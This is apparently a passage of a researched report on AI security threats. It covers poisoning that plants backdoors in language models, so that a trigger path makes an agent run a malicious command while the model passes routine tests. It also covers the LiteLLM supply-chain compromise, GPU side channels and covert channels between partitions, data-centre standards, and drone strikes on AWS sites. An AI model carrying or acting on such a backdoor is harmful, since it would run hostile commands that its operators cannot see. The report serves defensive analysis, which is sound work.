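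The more effective trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could easily occur on Anthropic's own computers, so the attacker would not have to supply the trigger. When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of test prompts, compared with 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests, so routine testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

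The 92.7 per cent figure makes the attack sound more reliable than it may be. If every prompt had the same chance of success, 8 per cent per try would be enough to produce it:

1 − (1 − 0.08)^32 = 0.93

The true average is probably higher, because some prompts will have worked better than others. An agent in daily use may also encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

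The attack took about 500,000 poisoned documents, a share of 0.1 per cent, which is 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. They trained one model this way, and it produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4 per cent of prompts.

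The later work extends the 2025 result to harmful behaviour and to post-training, but with smaller models and much more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because attacks were more successful on larger models in their tests. That may be right, but commercial models are orders of magnitude larger than the ones they tested, so it is a long extrapolation.

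### Worse models and slanted answers

A backdoor suits an attacker who has a particular target and wants to stay hidden. Other attackers want to make a model worse at everything. Some anti-AI activists have this aim, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes one old method, which is to give training examples the wrong labels. General damage is probably harder to hide than a backdoor, because the damaged model will do badly on the developer's routine tests. The developer can then go back to an earlier version.

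An attacker may also want a model that works well but gives slanted answers on certain subjects. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimates that the network publishes more than 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or about 3.6 million a year, according to the Romanian defence ministry website InfoRadar (2025). Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

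The American Sunlight Project suspects that the articles are meant for chatbots, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, however, its researchers describe influencing chatbots only as the network's "potential intent".

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, tried to measure the effect for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims 33 per cent of the time.

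That rate is high, but it covers only 15 stories that most people never ask about, so it is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would get a false answer. The network also copies its material from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have picked up a story from the original source. NewsGuard and another research group confirmed that some chatbots cited the network's sites directly. But a citation shows that the chatbot found the page in a search, not that it learned the claim in training.

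Academic researchers who ran their own audit later in 2025 disputed that hostile manipulation is the main problem, and warned against overstating the threat. In their view, a chatbot repeats propaganda mostly when its search finds little else, so subjects with little news coverage need more trustworthy material. Their audit was also narrow, and they called it preliminary. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a propagandist would benefit from choosing subjects that few others write about.

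The Pravda network publishes 250 articles about every 36 minutes, but these would probably affect a model much less than the same number of documents did in the poisoning experiments. Those experiments taught models to react to a trigger that almost nothing else in the training data mentioned. False stories about the war in Ukraine would probably have less effect because the training data also contains a great many accurate ones.

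### Tampered software and models

AI developers download many free software packages from public repositories such as PyPI, the main one for the Python programming language. Their computers often install new versions automatically, so an attacker who publishes one tampered version can reach thousands of organisations without attacking any of them directly.

On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets one program use language models from many companies. LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The malware in the two versions stole passwords and access keys and could spread to other machines. It also installed backdoors, here meaning ways back into the computer rather than hidden behaviour in a model.

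LiteLLM was a well-chosen target. It usually sits between a company's applications and its AI providers, so it often has access to the keys for all of them, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) thinks the attackers probably got in through Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws and had been compromised earlier. Berri AI, which maintains LiteLLM, also traced the attack to Trivy, according to VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*.

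The discovery was partly luck, because better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, raised the alarm after the malware caused crashes on his computer. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the crashes to a bug that made the malware start endless copies of itself.

The damage is hard to estimate. VPNCentral's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials after attackers pushed malicious versions* reports that LiteLLM's developers warned anyone who had installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day. At its usual rate, LiteLLM would have about 680,000 downloads in that period. Many of those would be older versions or repeat downloads by automated systems, so the number of victims was probably much smaller. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises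 thousands* reports that around 500,000 credentials are believed to have been stolen.

Developers also download finished models from public repositories such as Hugging Face and fine-tune them. If the original model has a backdoor, the new one may inherit it. Backdoors are harder to find in models than in ordinary software because a model consists of billions of numbers, which a programmer can't check by reading them as he would code. The NSA advises customers to ask model providers to certify that their training data contained no known compromised material. Even an honest provider's certificate would not rule out compromised material that the provider had failed to detect.

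### Why defence ministries worry

Armed forces increasingly use AI to sort intelligence and help choose targets. In *The Data Is the Target*, republished by Homeland Security Newswire, Probasco (2026) argues that this makes data corruption a possible military strategy. AI systems generally work better with more data, so militaries are tempted to mix information from their own sensors and spies with commercial and public sources. Enemies can plant forged documents and synthetic images in the public sources. They also have some control over data from the field, because they decide what a drone sees when it flies over their positions.

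Defence ministries that use commercial chatbots face a similar risk. ExecutiveGov notes that the Pentagon already uses commercial language models through its GenAI.mil platform, so it depends on data that others collected and cleaned.

Probasco describes a case in which the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to signals intelligence and open-source data. AI systems make mistakes without an enemy's help, so this isn't evidence of poisoning. But an enemy who could cause such a mistake on purpose might provoke a confrontation between two other countries.

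### What the NSA and CISA advise

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encouraged defence contractors and the owners of national security systems to review the guidance that the agencies released in May 2025. The guidance's ten general practices include using authoritative sources, recording where each piece of data came from, encrypting data, limiting who can access it and signing each version digitally. Most of these protect data that an organisation already has. A digital signature, for example, can show that nobody has changed a file since it was signed, but not whether the file was already poisoned.

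The guidance also has specific advice for each type of dataset:

- For lists of web addresses, the publisher should attach a digital fingerprint to each item, and users should discard anything that no longer matches.
- For sites such as Wikipedia, the publisher should copy pages in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for somebody to review them before releasing the copy.
- For general web crawls, developers should prefer material that appears on many different sites. Organisations that can't check such data properly should not use it yet.

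The first two measures should work well against the attacks they address, although Wikipedia's reviewers could still miss a subtle edit. The advice on web crawls is weaker, because one propagandist can publish the same claim on many sites, and the Pravda network has about 150 sites.

Souly and colleagues found that a small, fixed number of poisoned documents worked about equally well however much clean data surrounded them. This undermines the NSA's advice, given five months earlier, to add clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are only a few. Training on clean data after the poison did weaken one of the study's backdoors, so the advice may still have some value if developers save the clean data for last.

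According to the guidance, sudden, large changes in a system's performance also suggest an attack, while slow changes suggest that real-world conditions no longer match the training data. Watching for sudden changes could help operators detect corruption that harms overall performance, but it would not reveal a backdoor, which has no effect until someone triggers it.

### Can anyone detect the poison?

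To defend against poisoned data, developers can remove suspicious documents before training. During training, they can try to limit how much the model learns from unreliable examples. Afterwards, they can examine the model for signs of a backdoor or try to remove it with further training.

None of these defences is reliable against a skilled attacker. The NSA calls filtering at web scale a "best-effort endeavor" and doesn't prescribe a method. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) write in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for stopping OC5 attackers, that robust detection of hostile content "remains an open research problem" and that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They are unsure whether the necessary breakthroughs will come. Their group includes security staff from leading AI companies, who would have good reason to know if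 a working detector existed.

In the meantime, the draft requires companies to hold all outside data in an isolated area until it has passed automated screening and human review. Companies must also record which version of the detector checked which data, so that they can scan it again when detectors improve. People can't review everything, since one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 6,500 working years to read the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model. Reviewers would have to rely on the software to choose what they read, and the software is unlikely to select poisoned text that looks like ordinary prose.

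Hu and colleagues found that their most effective poisoned documents stated the trigger and the command in ordinary prose. These worked far better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could recognise more easily. They therefore think it is more practical to monitor what the finished agent does than to filter the training data. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored agent has to run a command to do any harm, and a company can block dangerous commands or ask a person to approve them. Monitoring helps much less against slanted answers, because a chatbot that gives one does nothing that a monitor would recognise as dangerous.

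## How could an attacker get in through chips, buildings and control systems?

An attacker who can't corrupt a model's training data or software can attack the machines it runs on. The attacker can alter a part before it reaches the data centre, exploit a flaw in equipment that several customers share, pick up signals that chips give off as they work, or take over the computers that control a building's cooling and power. Researchers have demonstrated flaws in shared equipment on real AI chips. There is much less public evidence of altered parts and hijacked cooling in AI data centres, and most of it comes from warnings and from attacks on other kinds of building.

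### Why AI data centres are harder to secure

Servers in an ordinary data centre can work independently, but an AI data centre has to work as a single engine, as SecurityWeek puts it, so its chips constantly exchange results. To save time, many of these systems let one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system.

This speed leaves few places to inspect traffic. Companies traditionally inspect the traffic that enters or leaves a building, but most of a training cluster's traffic runs between chips inside the building. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of existing security standards, finds that the inspection points these standards assume don't exist in the networks that link AI chips. Ordinary monitoring tools may also be too slow for that much traffic.

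Hardware in large clusters also fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a training run that has lasted weeks, according to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers therefore save the partly trained model at regular intervals so that they can resume from the last saved copy, or checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, so a thief has more files to target.

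Data center staff manage thousands of servers remotely through baseboard management controllers (BMCs), small computers on each server's main circuit board that work even when the server is switched off. A BMC can restart the server, change its start-up settings and update its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Malware in firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. The controllers share a management network, so an intruder who takes over that network may be able to spread through the whole cluster.

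SecurityWeek also reports on a study in which Lava Labs concludes that companies are building AI data centres faster than they are securing them. Among other problems, Lava Labs points to equipment that was designed for a single trusted operator but now serves unrelated customers.

### NIST's draft analysis

Guo and Tomlinson's draft, known as SP 800-239, came out in July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September. It starts from NIST's existing security guidance for scientific supercomputers and asks what is different about AI data centres. It divides an AI data centre into the same four zones as a supercomputer:

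| Zone | What it does | What is different from a supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Prepares data, trains models and runs them | More AI chips in each rack, very fast memory beside each chip, less precise arithmetic |
| Data storage | Holds training data, models and checkpoints | Far more video, audio and other unstructured data, and more exchange with outside systems |
| Access | Connects the data centre to users and outside networks | An "AI gateway" receives requests for the models, filters them and sends them to the right servers |
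| Management | Configures and monitors everything else | More logging and checking, because there are more users and stricter rules about data |

The access zone in AI infrastructure handles much more work than the one in a supercomputer, which serves a limited group of scientists, so it is also more exposed. Guo and Tomlinson call the AI gateway a chokepoint and want operators to log every query and answer there, which they expect to help expose distillation.

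The draft then describes 14 threats and challenges:

- Scale: constant hardware failures, and too much activity to monitor easily.
- Data: theft or poisoning of datasets and models.
- Compliance: privacy and security rules that require detailed records.
- Virtual environments: a program that escapes its isolated workspace and reaches the machine underneath.
- Denial of service: floods of requests that need a lot of computing.
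- Prompts: inputs that hijack a model or help someone copy it.
- Supply chain: tampered hardware, software, datasets or models.
- Shared use: leaks and interference between customers.
- Insiders: employees, contractors and now AI agents.
- Silent data corruption: faulty chips that give wrong answers without an error message.
- New attack tools: AI that finds and exploits flaws faster.
- Several sites: attacks on the links between data centres that train one model together.
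- Firmware: hostile code beneath the operating system.
- AI chips: flaws in the chips and their drivers, the software that controls them.

Silent data corruption can occur without an attacker, when defective chips pass the factory's tests. But it could help a saboteur, because engineers who are used to unexplained errors may not suspect a deliberate one.

The draft recommends six groups of remedies. Operators should strengthen the access zone, monitor usage, and check every user, device and program continuously instead of trusting whatever is already inside. They should also require human approval for critical actions such as releasing a model, plan for faults, and build in security and ways to verify it from the start.

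Responsibility is harder to assign because the operator, the tenant and the model's owner may be three different organisations. Suppose a hospital rents computing in a data centre to run a model that belongs to an AI company. The hospital needs to keep patient records from the other two. The AI company needs to protect its weights from the hospital and the operator. The operator has to assume that either of the others might bring in hostile code. Guo and Tomlinson call this a three-way "Trust Dilemma" and say that part of the answer is confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use.

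They describe what each party needs but don't list who must do what. Lawyers writing on Mondaq conclude that the draft treats security as a shared responsibility but puts more of the work on operators. That is probably unavoidable for firmware and management networks, which tenants can't touch. It is less obviously unavoidable for distillation. Under the draft, the data centre is expected to look for it, although a model's owner may know much more about what suspicious questions look like.

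The draft is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't rank the threats by likelihood or cost. At least one of its figures is unusable because it has no unit. The draft reports that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen "by more than 1,000" since 2018. It also leaves the site perimeter, the building and the controls for power and cooling to a separate project, although an attacker can stop the cooling without getting past any of the four zones.

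### Altered parts and firmware

A data centre contains parts from many countries, and an attacker can tamper with any of them in a factory, a warehouse or a lorry. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a hidden circuit in an AI chip could corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or extract information. Buyers can't easily switch suppliers, because only a few companies make the most important AI hardware.

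Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, are most worried about baseboard management controllers (BMCs). According to the report, the Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70 per cent of the world's BMC chips, and every Nvidia DGX server uses them. One successful attack on ASPEED could therefore affect a large share of the industry. Harris and Harris say we should expect China to be targeting the company already, but this is a guess about China's priorities and not evidence of tampering.

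BMCs have flaws. Guo and Tomlinson cite an analysis on Nvidia's website that describes ways to steal passwords, gain full remote access and move from the controller to the server it manages. An attacker who found such flaws before defenders did would not need to tamper with the hardware at the factory.

Demonstrations of attacks through altered parts are weaker. The 2025 survey's clearest example of model theft through hardware is the Hermes Attack, published by Zhu and colleagues in 2021. They extracted whole neural networks by reading unencrypted traffic between a server's processor and its GPU. The attack required physical access, so a technician or dishonest supplier could use it but a remote hacker couldn't. Nvidia's newer chips can protect this traffic, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) found the protection system complex, proprietary and hard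 for outsiders to inspect.

Harris and Harris also say that most transformer substations contain Chinese parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage, and that such electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers. They support the second claim with a Christian Broadcasting Network story, which is weak evidence for such a serious claim. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control every component from the mine to the finished installation. No country could do that soon, and Harris and Harris accept that security on this scale has to be weighed against speed.

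### From one customer to another

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on the same machine, and sometimes on the same chip. This saves money because a single customer may not need a whole GPU, but it also lets a spy legally rent space on the same hardware as a target. If a chip doesn't clear its memory properly after one job, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

*GPUBreach* (2026), by researchers at the University of Toronto, used an attack called Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same rows of memory cells so many times that electrical interference changes a bit, a 0 or a 1, in a neighbouring row. The team aimed these changes at the GPU's page tables, which record what memory each program may use. Corrupting a table let their program read and change any of the GPU's memory. They then used bugs in Nvidia's driver to take over the whole computer, as BleepingComputer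 explains in *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*.

The attacker needs permission to run an ordinary program on the GPU but doesn't need administrator rights, as Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, confirmed in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026). The attack also worked when the computer was using a standard protection that restricts which parts of its memory a GPU can reach. According to CyberInsider, the team reported the attack to Nvidia in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a reward for the discovery, and Nvidia said it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer.

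This is a serious result, but the researchers demonstrated it on GDDR6 memory. The chips that train the largest models generally use high-bandwidth memory instead, so the attack may not work on them. It is a more immediate problem for cloud companies that rent out cheaper GPUs.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) tested Nvidia's GH200, a more advanced product that joins a processor and a GPU in one module. Operators can divide its GPU into partitions that are supposed to isolate customers in hardware. The researchers found two leaks between these partitions.

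One leak comes from a feature that speeds up memory access. The GH200 counts how often the GPU uses each block of the CPU's memory, and after 256 uses it moves the block into the GPU's faster memory. All the partitions share one pool of counters, which runs out at about 360 to 380 blocks. If one customer's program uses up the pool, another customer's block doesn't move when it should, and that customer can measure the delay. The other leak comes from the shared driver, which takes longer to move a block when another customer's program keeps it busy.

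A spy needs his own partition on the same GPU as the victim to use either leak. The researchers used the counters to tell ten programs apart with 94 per cent accuracy. They used the driver to identify language models with about 90 per cent accuracy and to estimate the length of a prompt with an average error of 4.6 tokens. They didn't recover the text of the prompt or the model's weights.

They also used the leaks to send messages secretly between two cooperating programs in different partitions. The counters carried about 8,500 bits per second with 1.5 per cent errors. One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits, so sending it this way would take:

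8,000,000,000,000 / 8,500 = 941 million seconds, or about 30 years

The channel could send a 256-bit encryption key in about 0.03 seconds. It is too slow for stealing a large model, but an attacker could use it to steal the model's encryption key if they already had a program running where the key is.

Nvidia acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it doesn't consider them a security issue. It said that the leaked information is coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink, the fast connection between its chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. The leak is coarse, as Nvidia says, but it lets one customer find out which model another is running, so the partitions don't fully isolate customers as they are meant to.

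### Signals that leak out

Side-channel attacks work because a chip's power use, sound and electromagnetic field vary slightly with the calculation it is doing. The attacker needs a sensor close enough to pick up the signals but does not need a network connection. Intelligence agencies have long worried about such leaks, which they discuss under the name TEMPEST.

Harris and Harris watched a live demonstration in which an attacker worked out the architecture of a small AI model using only the power consumption of the hardware running it. They don't say who gave the demonstration, how accurate it was or how close the sensor had to be. The architecture would help a thief who already has the weights, but it isn't a copy of the model.

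Inspectors could also use power recordings to check what a data centre is doing, for example under an international agreement. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies this using 1,610 five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200, covering 17 open models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. If inspectors can learn what a data centre is doing from a power cable, so can spies with similar equipment in a similar place. However, a five-second recording from one chip is much cleaner than the combined signal from a building with thousands of chips.

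Experts disagree about how much an attacker could extract. The usual view is that these signals carry too little information to reveal a whole model but might reveal an encryption key. Harris and Harris think some states may be able to steal weights directly this way "under certain conditions". They redacted the passage that seems to support this, so outsiders can't assess the claim. Shielded rooms and greater distance from outside walls would reduce the signals, but most commercial standards require little of either.

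### Cooling and power controls

A modern building runs its pumps, valves and electrical equipment through small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers. Engineers often connect these to a network so that they or the manufacturer can adjust them remotely. An attacker who gets into that network may be able to send the same commands.

Liquid cooling leaves little time to react. Suppose that a rack draws 100 kilowatts and holds 100 litres of water, an invented but convenient amount, and that an attacker stops the pumps. Water needs about 4.2 kilojoules per litre to warm by one degree, so the temperature would rise by:

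100 / (100 × 4.2) = 0.24°C per second, or about 14°C per minute

Chips normally slow down or switch themselves off before heat destroys them, so the most likely result is an outage and some lost training, unless the attacker can also disable the safety systems. Repeated shutdowns could still be expensive for a company whose training run takes months.

*Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that attackers broke into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026 and raised the temperatures, so the shops had to throw away food. The case shows that one group can reach the same type of equipment at many sites, but a supermarket probably spends much less on security than an AI company. WilmerHale doesn't describe a similar attack on a data centre, but it warns that surveillance malware can hide in cooling and building-management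 systems as well as in servers.

The main difficulty may be organisational. The people who protect a company's models often don't choose its cooling pumps, and the cooling contractor may never have considered espionage.

### Renting space next to a rival

Many companies rent space for their own servers in a shared building, an arrangement called colocation. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, warn that American AI companies may be sharing buildings with Chinese ones without knowing it. Chinese intelligence laws can require those Chinese companies to help the state, and landlords rarely disclose who their other tenants are.

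The danger comes mostly from routine access. Servers need constant maintenance, often by short-term local contractors. A dishonest technician could hide a recording device near a rival's rack, or replace a component with an altered one, without hacking anything. Companies renting space in the same data center may also share cooling, power and management systems, so a flaw in any of these can affect several companies.

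The risk is probably highest in Southeast Asia, where Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are spending billions of dollars on data centres and American companies are competing for space in the same markets. Vacancies have been close to zero for three years, so tenants have little choice. Shah, a former national security official at the Commerce Department, and Feldman want companies to find out who their neighbouring tenants are. They also want minimum standards for access, staff and hardware. The US government has drafted several rules that would have helped, but none is in force.

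Shah and Feldman write that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. The share of capacity is more useful here, because the largest sites usually have one main user. They suggest that an American company could be training its most advanced models inches from a Chinese tenant. That seems unlikely for the biggest training runs, which fill whole campuses. Such proximity is more plausible for finished models, since a company that wants to serve customers quickly needs to run copies in many countries, and a stolen copy would work as well as the original.

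The article gives no example of a spy using colocation to steal from an AI company. It opens with a Chinese-owned facility near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming, which US officials shut down in 2024, but that case concerned surveillance of a military site. Colocation companies would also lose customers if a theft became public, and they have locked racks, cameras and access logs. These measures should stop a casual thief, but a technician with a good reason to open the rack could get past them.

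### IAPS: which weaknesses get too little attention

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and that sites outside the West will be especially vulnerable. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote the report, drawing on interviews and other input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security.

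The paper covers three weaknesses, chosen because they are specific to AI hardware, only states can exploit them, and no single company is responsible for fixing them. They are leaked signals, tampered hardware, and the removal of model weights by an attacker who is already inside. Such an attacker could send the weights out through the main network, the management network or a hidden channel.

IAPS is more hopeful about weights than about the other two. Weight files are so large that they are hard to remove unnoticed, and a data centre can limit how much data leaves it. The leaks in *PAGE404* support this argument, since a large model would take decades to extract through them. Signals are a harder problem because chip designs are secret and independent researchers can't easily test them.

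The report also gives an economic explanation for poor security. If a rival state steals a model, the whole country may suffer, but the company bears only part of the harm, so it has too little reason to invest in protection. Companies may also choose not to report breaches. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it believed the attacker was acting alone. IAPS wants governments to write a security standard, fund research, collect incident reports and move production of key parts out of China.

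### Gladstone: is every AI data centre open to China?

Gladstone AI makes a stronger claim in the Harris brothers' April 2025 report, which Perrigo's TIME article summarised in its headline, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. The brothers spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including laboratory staff, former spies and former special forces soldiers. In November 2024 they inspected a data centre that housed AI clusters for a large cloud company. Much of the published version is redacted, and nearly all of its sources are anonymous.

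The report mixes things that the authors saw, things that people told them and things that they concluded:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Power use can reveal a small model's architecture | The authors watched a demonstration |
| One kind of strike would close a $2 billion data centre for at least six months | An estimate by the site's own head of security |
| That strike would cost less than $20,000 | The judgement of a special forces operator |
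| An attacker stole intellectual property from a top company's AI data centre | Officials or operators told the authors, who don't name the company or the attacker |
| Another attack could have closed a similar site for months if it had succeeded | The same kind of second-hand account |
| An AI company left a serious weakness open for months | A former OpenAI researcher told the authors |
| China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory | A former defence official's assessment, which the authors share |
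| China knows all the laboratories' algorithmic secrets | The authors say that people should assume it |

The head of security and the former researcher were describing places they knew. The two accounts of attacks would be the most important evidence in the report if anybody could check them, but TIME doesn't give dates or say who was responsible. The authors infer China's success, reasoning that the laboratories are easy to penetrate and that China is able and willing to do it, so it must have done so already. They admit in a footnote that they have no specific information about which Chinese companies received the secrets.

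OpenAI told TIME that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to, that they appeared outdated, and that it has "a rigorous security program" under a committee of its board. TIME quotes no reply from a company that operates data centres. Harris and Harris say that security at the laboratories has improved somewhat. One former OpenAI researcher, who said he was guessing at the leaders' thinking, told the pair that the company's leaders know China has probably got in but don't care, because they expect no serious punishment for bad security.

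Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supported the general argument. He pointed out that criminal gangs had stolen intellectual property from Nvidia and that China's intelligence services are much more capable. Gladstone has a stake in the subject, because it advises the US government on AI security and the report recommends a good deal of new government work. That is a reason to want evidence others can examine, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

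Every AI data centre is plausibly vulnerable to China, since foreign states regularly break into much better protected government systems, but China hasn't necessarily penetrated them all. The large-scale distillation that American companies reported in 2026 is weak evidence against the strongest version of Gladstone's claim. If Chinese companies already had every American secret, they would have less reason to collect millions of answers through fake accounts. They might still do it, because knowing a method doesn't give them the finished model, and China's spies may not share everything they steal.

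## Would anyone attack a data centre by force?

Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and Ukrainian drones hit three Russian data centres that October. An attacker who only wants to shut down a data centre, rather than spy on it, can ignore the logins, the encryption and most of the locks. Iran and Ukraine were already at war, and it is much less clear whether a state would launch such an attack in peacetime to stop a rival's AI project. Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace.

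### The strikes of 1 March

On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against the UAE and other neighbours, hitting airports, hotels and oil and gas sites as well as American bases. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that drones directly struck two UAE data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone strike damaged an AWS data centre in Bahrain.

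AWS was slow to explain what had happened. In its first notice, quoted by 404 Media, it said that "objects" had struck a UAE site at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time and started a fire. The fire department then shut off the electricity, including the backup generators. AWS first mentioned drones nearly 36 hours after it reported the disruption, according to The Stack. The time of day is also uncertain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, puts the UAE strikes before sunrise, but 4.30 a.m. Pacific time is 4.30 p.m. in the UAE.

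AWS told customers in a notice quoted by Fortune (2026) that the drones had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that the water used to put out the fires had done further damage. About 60 AWS services failed or ran badly. People in the UAE had trouble with banking, payments and consumer apps.

Amazon warned from the start that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April, AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will 'take several months'* reports that AWS said that day it could not "reliably support customer applications" there.

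Bahrain had another disruption in late March after reports of drone activity (Verdict, citing Reuters), and a second AWS site there was damaged in April.

In September, AWS said it could not restore anything customers had kept only in one of the damaged UAE locations, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. In Bahrain, it had exhausted every option for recovering data that customers hadn't already moved. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) describes the losses as permanent. AWS promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

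Amazon's 2021 outage, which wasn't caused by an attack, lasted five hours, while the 2026 outage has lasted more than six months. That makes Gladstone AI's warning of a six-month closure look more plausible than it did in 2025.

### What Iran said, and whether it aimed at Bahrain

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) told state media that the attacks were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used these data centres for military work. It suggests that Iran may instead have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf, use up its neighbours' air defences or make ordinary people feel the effects of the war.

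RUSI also thinks that Iran very probably hit the UAE sites on purpose, because its other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data centre is a large target. The evidence that Iran targeted the Bahrain site is weaker. AWS said only that a drone had struck close to its building, and RUSI and Clancy and Naugle both attribute the damage to debris. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian state media claimed the IRGC had targeted the site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. These accounts may all be true, since a drone aimed at a building can miss it, but Iran also had an obvious reason to present an accident as a success.

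After the strikes, Iran threatened many more companies. The Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of AWS, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that in late March the IRGC named 18 companies, including American technology firms and the Emirati AI company G42. Clancy and Naugle report that Iran then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Iran has not carried out that threat.

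TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data infrastructure in Bahrain in July, after President Trump suspended a ceasefire. The IRGC said it had used cruise missiles in retaliation for American air strikes on a nuclear power plant that Iran was building. Nobody had independently verified the claim when AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* appeared, and neither Amazon nor Bahrain had commented. The site had had problems since March, so outsiders can't easily tell how much damage any July strike added.

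The threats continued into October, when the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments and investors not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies.

### Why the spare sites did not save the service

Cloud companies expect data centres to fail, so they divide each of their regions, such as the UAE, into "availability zones", which are physically separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network equipment. Fast connections join the zones, so a customer can run the same program in several of them and carry on if one catches fire.

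This spare capacity is expensive. Suppose a company spreads its work evenly over three zones and wants to keep running if it loses any one of them. The two remaining zones would have to do all the work, so each zone needs enough capacity for half of it, and the company pays for 1.5 times the capacity it uses.

Many databases also keep three copies of each record, one per zone, and accept a change only when at least two copies agree. For a company set up in this way, losing zones has the following effects:

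| Zones still working | Capacity, as a share of the work | Copies of the data | What customers notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 150 per cent | Three | Nothing |
| Two | 100 per cent | Two | Little or nothing |
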